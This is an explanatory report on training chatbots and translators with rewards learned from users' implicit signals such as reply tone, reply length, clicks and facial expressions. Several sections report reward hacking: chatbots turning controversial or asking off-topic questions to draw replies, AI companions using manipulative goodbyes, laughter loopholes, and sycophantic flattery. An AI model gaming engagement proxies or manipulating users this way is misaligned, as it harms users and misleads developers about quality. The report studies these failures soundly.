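# Learning a Reward from Users' Implicit Behavioural Signals

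## What implicit signals are and how a reward is learned from them

Systems that write for people, such as chatbots and machine translators, can be trained on what users do after they see an output. The more familiar method is to ask paid annotators or users for ratings. Implicit signals are behaviours that users show without being asked for feedback, such as replying warmly, clicking, rephrasing a question or abandoning a conversation. Developers turn these behaviours into a reward, which is a score for each output, and train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

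Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to pack for four days' walking in Scotland in October and gets a list of sixty items. They write back that it all has to fit in a 30-litre bag, and the chatbot cuts the list to fifteen. The user answers, "perfect, hadn't thought of a merino base layer, does it have to be an expensive one?", receives three paragraphs on wool, and closes the window without ever using a rating button.

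The user's behaviour still provides plenty of evidence. The second message restates the request with an added constraint, which suggests that the sixty-item list wasn't what the user wanted. The third message is warm, longer than the second, and repeats a phrase from the chatbot's answer, so the user apparently found something useful in that answer. The exit is harder to interpret, because the user may have got what they wanted or may have lost patience with the wool.

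### Implicit signals and explicit feedback

An implicit signal is something a user does for their own purposes that a developer reads as evidence of quality. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as stars, a thumbs-up or a written rating. Because the difference is the user's purpose, an implicit signal can still be a clear criticism. "No, that's the wrong year" is one example, since the user writes it to get the right year. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses "implicit" in this sense for follow-up messages, meaning the user's next message after a model's response. Its scheme, taken from earlier work, has one class for praise and four for dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. Praise is the closest of these to explicit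 feedback, since "great job!" does little for the user's own task.

The literature does not use "implicit" consistently. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot on Love Reactions, heart emoji that users attach to a message by pressing and holding it, and called these signals implicit. But choosing a heart is a deliberate act of approval, so by purpose it belongs with explicit feedback. Its main weakness is also that of stars and thumbs: few users give one (about 0.1% of messages receive a heart). The classification is not entirely clear, though, because users often send a heart to end a conversation, which is closer to saying goodbye than to rating an answer.

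Zhang, Mao and colleagues make the opposite mistake in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026). They call clicks and purchases "explicit behavioral feedback", in contrast to the directions shoppers give in conversation, because, they argue, a purchase directly reveals whether a recommendation succeeded. But people buy a product to have it, not to give feedback, so a purchase is an implicit signal, though an unusually strong one. Kelly and Teevan's 2003 bibliography, *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, lists purchasing beside saving and bookmarking.

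### Why not simply ask

Implicit signals are useful mostly because users rarely give explicit feedback. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *UXBench* that pressing a like or dislike button does almost nothing to finish the user's task and brings no immediate benefit. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, they found 65 dislikes, 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. They identified the repeats and rephrasings using text-matching rules and a language model check, so some won't reflect dissatisfaction, but together they outnumber the dislikes by more than 200 to 1.

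Figures from a coding assistant inside Google are similar. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers through about 36,000 turns over nine weeks. Developers gave thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Their prompts expressed positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, and nearly all of it was negative. The developers who leave ratings are a small, self-selected group, and the rest may not share their preferences.

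Better-designed feedback controls would help somewhat. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 products with generative features that ask for feedback, and found controls that were hard to discover, unclear terms and little attention to what users gain from giving feedback. Even with better design, asking for feedback interrupts people. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), participants were told to vote on a chatbot's messages but cast too few votes for a good training signal.

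Paid annotators do answer, but they follow researchers' guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) note in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* that users' own conversations also resemble those the system will have next, and that learning from them adds no annotation cost.

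Kelly and Teevan reported the general view that implicit signals are less accurate than explicit feedback, and attributed their appeal to their quantity. But explicit feedback can also be unreliable. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) found no correlation between eBay users' star ratings of translated product titles and experts' ratings of the same titles. Some users may have been rating the product or the photograph. Frik and colleagues recount that when a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI named a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one contributing factor.

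### Where the idea came from

Work on implicit signals began in information retrieval, the study of search. In a 1994 experiment summarised by Kelly and Teevan, Morita and Shinoda had eight people read and rate a total of about 8,000 newsgroup articles over six weeks. The participants spent longer on articles they rated interesting. Selecting the articles they read for more than 20 seconds found 30% of the interesting ones, and 70% of the articles selected were interesting. Such studies were needed because, as Dumais wrote in *SIGIR 2003 Workshop Report*, researchers relied on explicit judgements to tune ranking algorithms but could hardly get any in most applications. According to Microsoft, clicks on results pages have driven improvements in search engines since the early 2000s. Work on systems that generate text came later, with Kreutzer and colleagues studying translation in 2018 and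 Jaques and colleagues studying open-ended chat in 2019.

### From behaviour to reward

Most of these systems learn a reward in the same way. Let x be the context, such as the conversation so far, and y the system's output. Let q be the quality of that output, which nobody observes; for simplicity, it is 1 for good and 0 for bad. Let s be the behaviour that followed, for example 1 if the user said thank you and 0 if not. The logs contain x, y and s. Developers fit a model that predicts the behaviour from the context and the output, written P(s | x, y), and use its prediction as the reward.

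Pang and colleagues did this with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public Meta chatbot. In one version, they labelled a bot message good if the user's next message had at least 20 words. They then trained a classifier to predict that label from the conversation and the bot's message alone. The classifier can therefore score a message that nobody has seen yet, whereas a recorded reaction exists only for a message that some user saw. A model that scores outputs in this way is called a reward model. The system being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each context.

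The data is logged feedback, a record of the outputs an earlier system showed users and how they reacted. It contains nothing about outputs the system did not show, so if the old chatbot never answered in verse, the log has no reactions to verse. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from such a fixed log, without trying new outputs on users. Kreutzer and colleagues used this approach because a company wants to test a new translation system before customers see its mistakes.

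Offline training has a characteristic weakness. Far from anything in the log, the reward model is guessing, and a policy that maximises the reward will drift towards the most flattering guesses. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before this training. The policy then maximises

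average reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, β is the weight of the penalty, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Suppose the reference model gives a particular answer to a question once in a thousand times, and the policy learns to give it half the time. That answer alone adds 0.5 × ln 500, or about 3.1, to the sum. Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot without this penalty, using a reward that included a bonus for asking questions. It asked one every turn, in maximum-length sentences that made little sense. The penalised versions kept to plausible English and became more cheerful and polite.

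### The assumption underneath

Training does not use the quality q. It uses behaviour as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for q, and this works only if s depends on y mainly through q. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) state a strict version of this condition in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, in which the context and the output have no further influence on the behaviour once the quality is fixed.

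Some invented numbers show why this is enough. Suppose users say thank you after 10% of good answers and 2% of bad ones, whatever the topic and whatever the wording. Then

P(s = 1 | x, y) = 0.02 + 0.08 × P(q = 1 | x, y)

The predicted rate of thanks rises linearly with the chance that the answer is good, so ranking answers by either gives the same order. This holds even though nine in ten good answers get no thanks. Xie and colleagues prove the same for whole policies. A policy's gain in predicted signal over some known bad policy equals its gain in true quality multiplied by a constant, the gap between the average signal after good outputs and after bad ones (0.08 in the example). Learning needs more data if this gap is small, and training makes the system worse if it is negative.

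The sign of that gap has to come from outside the log, because a set of long and short replies doesn't show which of them mean satisfaction. Xie and colleagues assume that random actions are wrong more often than not. In their experiment, a program had to name handwritten digits and saw a picture of a one when it was right and a zero when it was wrong, without being told which picture meant which. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a program that received the reward directly. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) instead assumed that Twitter users do not value a tweet on which they click "See less often", and used this anchor to estimate how strongly each other behaviour implies value. Retweets ranked above replies, and replies above clicks. Dialogue researchers have mostly just assumed that long replies are good and short ones bad,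 and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their signals are coarse proxies.

In practice the assumption fails in three ways.

The behaviour can have other causes. A long reply may be an angry one, since people also reply to posts out of anger, as Milli and colleagues observe. A page can sit open on a screen while nobody reads it. Nam and colleagues list personality and stress among the things that affect a developer's prompts. Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused. With the invented numbers from earlier, suppose that a chirpy tone doubles the rate of thanks at any level of quality. A chirpy answer with an even chance of being good would then score 12%, while a plain answer that is certainly good would score 10%.

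Theorists have loosened the strict condition to allow for some of this. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the behaviour depend on the output as well as on its quality, which would cover the chirpy tone. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) lets it depend on who the user is. Neither paper allows both kinds of dependence at once, though real chat logs surely contain both.

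Users may also leave no signal after a response. About a third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues logged consisted of a single prompt, with no follow-up message. Some of those developers will have got a complete answer and gone back to work, so a reward that counts a missing follow-up as failure would penalise answers that had worked.

Finally, the policy can learn to raise the reward by eliciting the behaviour without improving the quality that behaviour is meant to indicate, which is known as reward hacking. When Pang and colleagues selected messages for their chance of getting any reply at all, the chatbot became more controversial, possibly because provoked users write back. A check of the old logs can miss this problem entirely, because behaviour and quality may be correlated well enough in the earlier system's outputs, but training then pushes the policy towards outputs where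 they are not.

### How researchers measure success

Companies run an A/B test to find out whether a newly trained model changes what users do. The test assigns users at random to two versions and compares their behaviour. Randomisation rules out most other explanations for a difference, but the test cannot show that quality rose if the behaviour it compares is the signal the model was trained on.

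Where live users are unavailable, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to predict whether real users had reacted well or badly to a response, with equal numbers of good and bad reactions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the responses that users liked but only 61.5% of those they disliked, and all 26 models were better at recognising liked responses. A judge with that bias will tend to miss irritation that would show up in users' implicit signals.

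Studies in this literature often report a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between the average sentiment of a developer's prompts over four weeks and whether that developer used the assistant in the next four. The association is real but weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in use.

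Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. If two raters agree on a share p of items and would agree on a share c by chance, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two raters who checked Nam and colleagues' sentiment labels reached 0.72. With three equally common labels, c = 1/3, so a kappa of 0.72 would mean agreeing on about 81% of items. Kappa drops as the task gets finer. Liu and colleagues reached 0.74 when sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 with six categories. The eBay experts who gave stars to translated titles reached 0.12 on a version of kappa for several raters. A different set of experts, who only had to accept or reject a user's existing rating, reached 0.45.

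## Using the tone and length of users' replies

The first place to look for an implicit signal in a chat log is the user's follow-up message. A program can pick out warm replies and long ones, like the packing user's answer to the shorter list, in millions of conversations, too many for people to read. Detecting these replies doesn't show whether a chatbot improves when developers reward it for getting them, and rewarding warmth has quite different effects from rewarding length.

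### Turning a reply into a label

Developers measure tone by running a second model on the user's reply. Pang and colleagues used a sentiment classifier trained on tweets, which sorts messages into positive, neutral and negative. One of their labels marked a chatbot's message as good if the user's reply was positive and had at least five words, and a looser label also counted neutral replies. They set the five-word minimum because the classifier performed poorly on very short messages and because a very short reply probably means the user isn't interested in talking. Another label counted only joyful replies of at least five words, using an emotion classifier with seven outputs (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral).

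In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) measured tone on a finer scale with DeepMoji, a model that estimates how likely each of 64 common emoji is to accompany a message. They gave happier emoji higher weights and used the weighted sum of these likelihoods as the reward.

All of these labels assume that the user's tone reflects how good the chatbot's last message was. A sarcastic reply such as "Oh wonderful, sixty more things to carry up a mountain" can be mislabelled as positive because its words are cheerful, although DeepMoji does well on sarcasm tests and might catch it. Sincere replies can mislead too. If a chatbot asks kindly about someone's dog and they answer, "She died on Tuesday, I still can't go into the kitchen", they are sad about the dog, but a sentiment label marks the chatbot's question as a bad message.

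Laughter is simpler to detect. Jaques and colleagues counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's reply, on the theory that laughter builds solidarity between people. But users also laugh at mistakes, as in "haha no, Sydney isn't the capital". In their 2019 study, Jaques and colleagues called laughter extremely rare, and only the chatbots trained with a KL penalty got any in their best conversations. Chatbots trained to make users laugh became very supportive and cheerful.

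Reply length is usually scored with a threshold, and replies above it count as approval. Pang and colleagues tried thresholds of five and 20 words, reasoning that people who are unwilling to spend time on a conversation write less. But a complaint such as "I have asked you three times now not to bring up my ex, and every time you say sorry and then you do it again" has 25 words, so it would count as approval under either threshold. Length is still used as a reward. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes a method that plans a chatbot's replies to maximise the total length of what the user writes, as a proxy for engagement, and mentions that many providers charge by the amount of text.

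The crudest label is whether the user replied at all. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, marked the last message or last few messages of each conversation as bad and everything before them as good. Jaques and colleagues had also used conversation length, but they gave message n of an N-turn conversation the reward

γ^(N − n) × N

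where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the ninth message of a ten-turn conversation scores 5 and the fifth scores about 0.3. The messages just before the user left therefore get the most credit under one scheme and the least under the other, and nothing in the log can settle which is right.

The any-reply label handles polite goodbyes poorly. Suppose the user writes, "That's everything, thank you, good night!", the chatbot answers "Good night!", and the user leaves. The chatbot's farewell got no reply, so it counts as a bad message. A chatbot that answered with a question might have got another reply and a better score.

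### Selecting replies by each cue

Pang and colleagues compared several of these labels by training a separate classifier for each on the same 3.1 million BlenderBot messages, which date from August 2022 to January 2023. At each turn, BlenderBot produced 20 candidate replies and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. BlenderBot itself was not retrained.

The labels were hard to predict. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad messages, where guessing scores 50%, the classifiers were right 76.1% of the time for the 20-word threshold, 67.8% for any reply and 67.5% for joy. Pang and colleagues also tried labels based on the rest of the conversation, such as how many more messages the user would send, or how many words in total. Accuracy stayed below 60%, and they dropped those labels. A single message apparently affects the rest of a conversation too little for a classifier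 to learn from such labels.

Crowdworkers then compared each selected reply with the ordinary BlenderBot reply to the same conversation. Five people judged each pair on whether the replies were sensible, engaging and friendly, and the majority decided. GPT-3.5 separately assessed whether each reply was controversial or unfriendly. In the table, the change in win rate is the percentage of pairs the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost.

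| Label used to select replies | Change in win rate | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Replied: any reply came | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Length (k=20): reply of 20 or more words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joy and length: joyful reply of 5 or more words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply made the chatbot more controversial and did not make crowdworkers prefer it. The 20-word threshold did best in the comparisons. Selecting for joy did almost as well and halved the share of controversial replies. Both gains are statistically significant at the 5% level but moderate. The 12-point lead, for example, consists of 43% wins, 31% losses and 26% ties.

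Some of the gain may come from having 20 candidates to choose from. Pang and colleagues also tried picking the candidate that BlenderBot gave the highest probability, with no information from users, and this beat the baseline by 3 points. The 20-word label beat that method by 7.5 points, and joy beat it by 4. They tested each label on 100 pairs at first and gave only the more promising ones another 100, which tends to favour labels that were lucky in the first 100.

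The behaviour percentages are each based on 200 replies, so the baseline's 17.0% is 34 replies and the 24.5% is 49. The halving under joy is unlikely to be chance, but the rise in unfriendly replies under the 20-word threshold, from 18 to 25, easily could be. Pang and colleagues treat the length-based labels as a group that tends to produce more controversial or unfriendly replies. That tendency is clearer for the any-reply label than for the 20-word threshold, which left the controversial share unchanged.

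The LLM judge adds some uncertainty. When choosing the better of two replies, GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers on only 64.5% of pairs, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers. On the simpler questions about behaviour, it matched the researchers more than 90% of the time. But if 17% of replies are controversial, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time, so the 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

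Every label also made the chatbot ask for information more often. The share of replies that did so rose from 32.5% to between 41% and 60%, and some of the questions had little to do with the conversation. Asking a question is an easy way to get a reply. When Pang and colleagues excluded replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the lead over the baseline grew to 15.9 points for the 20-word label and 16.8 for joy, which suggests that a filter for bad behaviour would combine well with either.

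A less controversial chatbot may not be a better one, though. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may prevent discussion of serious matters, such as indignation about social injustice or something unfortunate in the user's day. They did not test for this, but it seems likely. Someone who has just lost their job will rarely write a joyful reply, so selecting for joy would favour chatbot responses that change the subject.

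No users chatted with the new versions. For the 20-word label, the classifier's average score, roughly its estimate of the chance that the user writes a long reply, rose from 0.33 for the baseline's responses to 0.71 for the selected ones. But the classifier made that selection, so a higher score was guaranteed. Only a live test could show whether users would have written more.

### Conversation length and returning users

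Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, and its researchers could run live tests. Irvine and colleagues assume that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They argue that a chatbot meant as entertainment should be optimised for engagement. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which they tuned on novels after finding that ordinary conversational data made it bland. A reward model trained on Chai's logs chose the best of four candidate replies.

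A month-long A/B test compared three reward models with no reward model, giving each version its own group of new users. The first model predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of regenerating it, and the third predicted both. Retention here means the fraction of users still chatting on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
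|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, about 13% would have stayed with the best one. The retention figures have error margins of about 4.5 points. Most interestingly, rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many extra users. The abstract links a 70% increase in conversation length to a rise of over 30% in retention, but in this test the version with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

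Conversation length also depends on things other than what a chatbot says. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. If a log mixes conversations from fast and slow servers, a reward model might wrongly attribute the resulting differences in length to the wording of the replies.

Chai's continuation label is almost the same as Pang and colleagues' any-reply label, but Irvine and colleagues present it as a success and Pang and colleagues present it as a warning. The findings are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Irvine and colleagues counted messages and returning users, but did not report what the chatbot was saying to keep them. Pang and colleagues examined the replies but had no live users. Chai's test shows that the method changes behaviour at scale, which Pang's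 could not. It doesn't show that users were better off, and the result for controversial replies is a good reason not to assume they were. A reward model built to predict engagement can also fail to predict it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of Meta's work on engaging chatbots, describes a version that won more than 70% of comparisons according to the reward model while real engagement fell.

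An experiment on farewells shows that people can reply to a message without approving of it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion's answer varied at random. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a polite farewell and 3.60 more after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Versions that pleaded with the user or pretended to grab their arm also raised the count.

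Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In 75.4% the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% they were replying politely, often to avoid giving offence. A label that counts any reply as a success would score the chatbot's farewell as good in all these conversations. They also tested commercial companion apps and found manipulative answers to 37.4% of goodbyes across five of them. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, 13.5%, so a company's use of an engagement reward does not by itself predict how its chatbot handles a goodbye.

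Very long conversations can be a sign of trouble. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Messages that expressed romantic interest tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. The study can't show whether such messages prolong conversations or result from heavy use, and 19 people who reported harm are not typical users. But a reward model trained on logs like these to predict conversation length would probably treat romantic interest as a strong predictor.

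### Facial expressions as feedback on drawings

The same approach works for outputs other than text, using the viewer's facial expressions instead of replies. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used it to improve Sketch RNN, a model that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. They first had seven people rate 30 sketches in front of a webcam while software estimated the intensity of their expressions. Ratings rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with concentration (−0.58), which looks like frowning, and sadness (−0.41). This gave them some evidence about which expressions meant approval, though from a very small group.

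Jaques and colleagues then recorded the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches. Because some people's resting faces look happier than others', they measured each expression against that person's average. Sketch RNN represents every drawing as a list of 128 numbers. They trained one network to predict viewers' expressions from those numbers, and a second to adjust the numbers so that the predicted expressions improved. They had fewer than 70 reactions for each kind of drawing, which was enough only because the representation was compact.

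In a double-blind test with 76 new viewers, the adjusted model's sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness. Changes in contentment and concentration were in the intended direction but not significant. In another test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches, preferring the adjusted model's 2,843 times (about 62%) and the original's 1,770 times (about 38%). This test matters more because it measured people's preferences directly.

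The signal was still noisy. People smiled at the idea of a machine drawing and at their own faces on the screen, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Earlier research had found that people also smile when they are frustrated. Viewers' expressions drifted as they saw more sketches, so the same frown could mean something different ten drawings later. The new model also drew cats with larger, smiling faces, and viewers may smile back at these even if the drawings are no better.

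*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) tracked the gaze and mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers as they read chatbots' answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%.

### From real reactions to simulated emotions

Early chatbots trained on users' tone made users sound happier but were no better to talk to. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues trained several versions of a chatbot on a mixture of rewards that included users' sentiment and laughter. The version that drew the most positive reactions from new users got an average quality rating of 1.98 out of 7, compared with 2.65 for the original chatbot. A version trained on users' sentiment alone got 2.60. Each chatbot received only about 40 ratings, so the margins of error are wide, but no trained version scored higher than the original on quality.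 The trained versions also repeated themselves more, possibly because the log of training conversations was small and only a narrow range of them had earned high rewards.

Since 2025, researchers have returned to emotion as a reward, using much stronger models and mostly simulated users. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot from Alibaba's Qwen family on conversations with simulated people, each played by a language model with a persona, background, goal and hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make that person feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

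The chatbot's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. In ordinary small talk it rose from 37.8 to 62.1. These are much bigger gains than anyone got from real users' reactions, but the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing. The results therefore show that the chatbot learned to please upset people as simulated by DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the emotion scores agree with established psychological questionnaires. This makes the scores more credible, but it doesn't rule out habits that score well with simulated users and irritate real people. They noticed one such tendency in versions that did not write out their reasoning before replying, which drifted towards safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

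Simulation solves the problem of users who sound sad whatever the chatbot says, such as someone grieving for a dog. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) generates several replies to the same message and has a simulated user react to each. A positive reaction scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. The training signal is each reply's score relative to the others, so if every reply leaves the user sad, none is penalised for it. Real logs can't support this comparison directly, because a real user sees only one reply. *EIBench* (2026) instead follows a simulated user through the conversation and rewards each message that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage.

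Other recent work gives users' reactions a smaller role. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains agents to complete tasks for simulated customers and rewards them mainly for success. It uses the customer's next message only to divide credit among the agent's steps. This raised average performance across nine kinds of task, but the gains were concentrated in telecoms support, where reactions were informative, and performance on some other tasks fell. In emotional support, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a move towards judges that grade replies against written criteria. It argues that the criteria should change during a conversation, since someone may want reassurance at first and practical advice later. A fixed preference for joyful replies doesn't allow for this change.

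Laughter has also been tried again as a reward, and it remains difficult to use. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) rewarded a chatbot according to a language model's estimate of the probability that the other speaker would respond with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the chatbot's own message multiplied that probability by nearly 600 on average. Earlier laughter from the other speaker also raised the score, whatever the chatbot had said. Larson removed laughter from both sides of the transcript before scoring, which eliminated most of the effect, though a few expressions such as "xD" still raised the score. The trained chatbot did not exploit these loopholes, but it didn't become much funnier either. Its humour score rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance, and two repeat tests also fell short.

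## Using word overlap with what the user wrote

Comparing the system's words with the user's can show which words in a message were wrong, whereas the tone or length of a user's reply reflects only on the message as a whole. If the user writes first, as in a search, developers can count how many of the user's words appear in the output. If the system writes first, as when it drafts an email, they can measure how much of the draft the user keeps. The overlap is an implicit signal in both cases because people search and edit for their own purposes.

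### Overlap with a reference text

Most research on word overlap has nothing to do with users' behaviour. It compares an output with a reference text, which is a good answer that a person or another model has written. The best-known measure is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu* to evaluate machine translation. BLEU scores a text by the share of its words and short phrases that also appear in the reference, with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. With equal weights for each phrase length, the formula is

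BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that the reference contains. B is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), for a reference of r words and an output of c words. An eight-word translation of a sentence whose reference has ten words therefore keeps only 78% of its score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. ROUGE, a related measure, counts how much of the reference the output covers.

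Overlap with a reference can work well as a reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of chatbot answers with five reference answers from strong language models. People preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs. They preferred the longer answer in 65.1%, and the answer that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored higher in 76.7%. Training a small Qwen model to raise its BLEU score improved its average on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, almost as much as training with the reward model (45.9). But the references came from existing datasets and other models, so this reward contains no information about how users behaved.

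### Matching product titles to shoppers' searches

The eBay study by Kreutzer and colleagues used shoppers' own words instead. When someone searches eBay in Spanish, the site translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their English titles into Spanish. Each time a shopper clicked a translated title, eBay stored it with the original title and the query. To limit errors from query translation and search, Kreutzer and colleagues removed cases where translation had left the query unchanged, or where more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

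They assumed that shoppers want what they search for and will probably be happy with a title that uses their words. One shopper typed "candado bicicleta" (bicycle padlock) and clicked a title that contained "Bicicleta" twice but translated "lock" as "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock. The title matched one of the two query words, so it scored 0.5. A title that also contained "candado" would have scored 1.

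The printed formula gives a different answer:

score = (1/T) × Σ match(yₜ, q)

Here T is the number of words in the title, and match(yₜ, q) is 1 if word t of the title appears in the query q and 0 otherwise. The title has 16 words, two of which match, so the formula gives 2/16, or 0.125. The example instead uses the share of query words that the title contains, which is the normal meaning of "recall", the study's name for the score. The reported averages of 46% to 68% must also be shares of query words, since few titles consist mainly of words from a search. Dividing by the title's length would also lower the score for every brand name and measurement that the shopper hadn't typed.

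The shopper clicked this title even though "candado" was missing, perhaps because of the photograph. In this study, the click only determines which titles enter the log. The score comes from the query, which the shopper typed before seeing any title, so the score reflects the shopper's vocabulary more than their reaction to the translation.

Kreutzer and colleagues trained the model with a separate reward for each word of a translation, 1 if it matched a word in the shopper's query and 0 otherwise. They allowed small spelling differences because shoppers make typing errors. Taken literally, their rule lets any two-letter word match any other, so "de" would match "un". With this reward alone, the model would learn to write only query words, because no other word is rewarded. The ideal title for the padlock would be "candado bicicleta", which leaves out the alarm. They therefore combined the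 reward with ordinary training, in which the model learns to reproduce the logged translations word by word, including the parts the shopper never asked about.

### The failure of star ratings

eBay also collected explicit feedback on its translations. Shoppers could hover over a title to see the English original and then rate the translation from one to five stars. They gave about 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles got five stars.

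The shoppers' ratings did not correlate with experts' ratings (the rank correlation was −0.05 for 1,000 titles that three bilingual experts re-rated). For example, shoppers gave one star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, and the experts gave it an average of 4.66. But the experts barely agreed with each other either (a kappa of 0.12), so their ratings were a poor standard, and the shoppers' stars may have contained some real information that this comparison missed. Another three experts, who only had to accept or reject shoppers' ratings, accepted 42.3% of them. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

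A training experiment gave stronger evidence that the star ratings were a poor training signal. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation model on the ratings, then repeated the training with the ratings shuffled among the translations. Both versions scored 28.19 BLEU, slightly below the 28.38 of the model they started from. The training method could learn from a good signal. When they replaced the stars with simulated ratings based on reference translations, the score rose to 30.19, and shuffling the simulated ratings brought it back to 28.20. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up study, also attributes the lack of improvement to unreliable ratings.

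A reward model trained on the star ratings was no better. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with shoppers' actual ratings, and it greatly overrated translations with serious mistakes. A translation model trained using the reward model received higher predicted ratings, but its BLEU score hardly changed.

### What the overlap reward added

The overlap reward did better than the stars, but most of the improvement in the final system came from somewhere else.

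| Training on eBay's logs | BLEU | Query words matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 45.96% |
| All translations in the star-rating log, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 62.92% |
| All translations in the search log, without the overlap reward | 34.39 | 63.21% |
| Search log with the overlap reward | 34.52 | 68.12% |

The full method raised BLEU by about 6 points and the share of matched query words by about 22 points. (Kreutzer and colleagues give the second gain as 12 points in their text, which doesn't fit their figures.) But training on all the logged translations produced nearly all of the BLEU gain. The starting model was trained on general material such as parliamentary proceedings and film subtitles, with no product titles, whereas the logs were full of titles translated by eBay's own system. Training only on the translations that contained every query word gave a BLEU score of 34.17,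 and training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.13.

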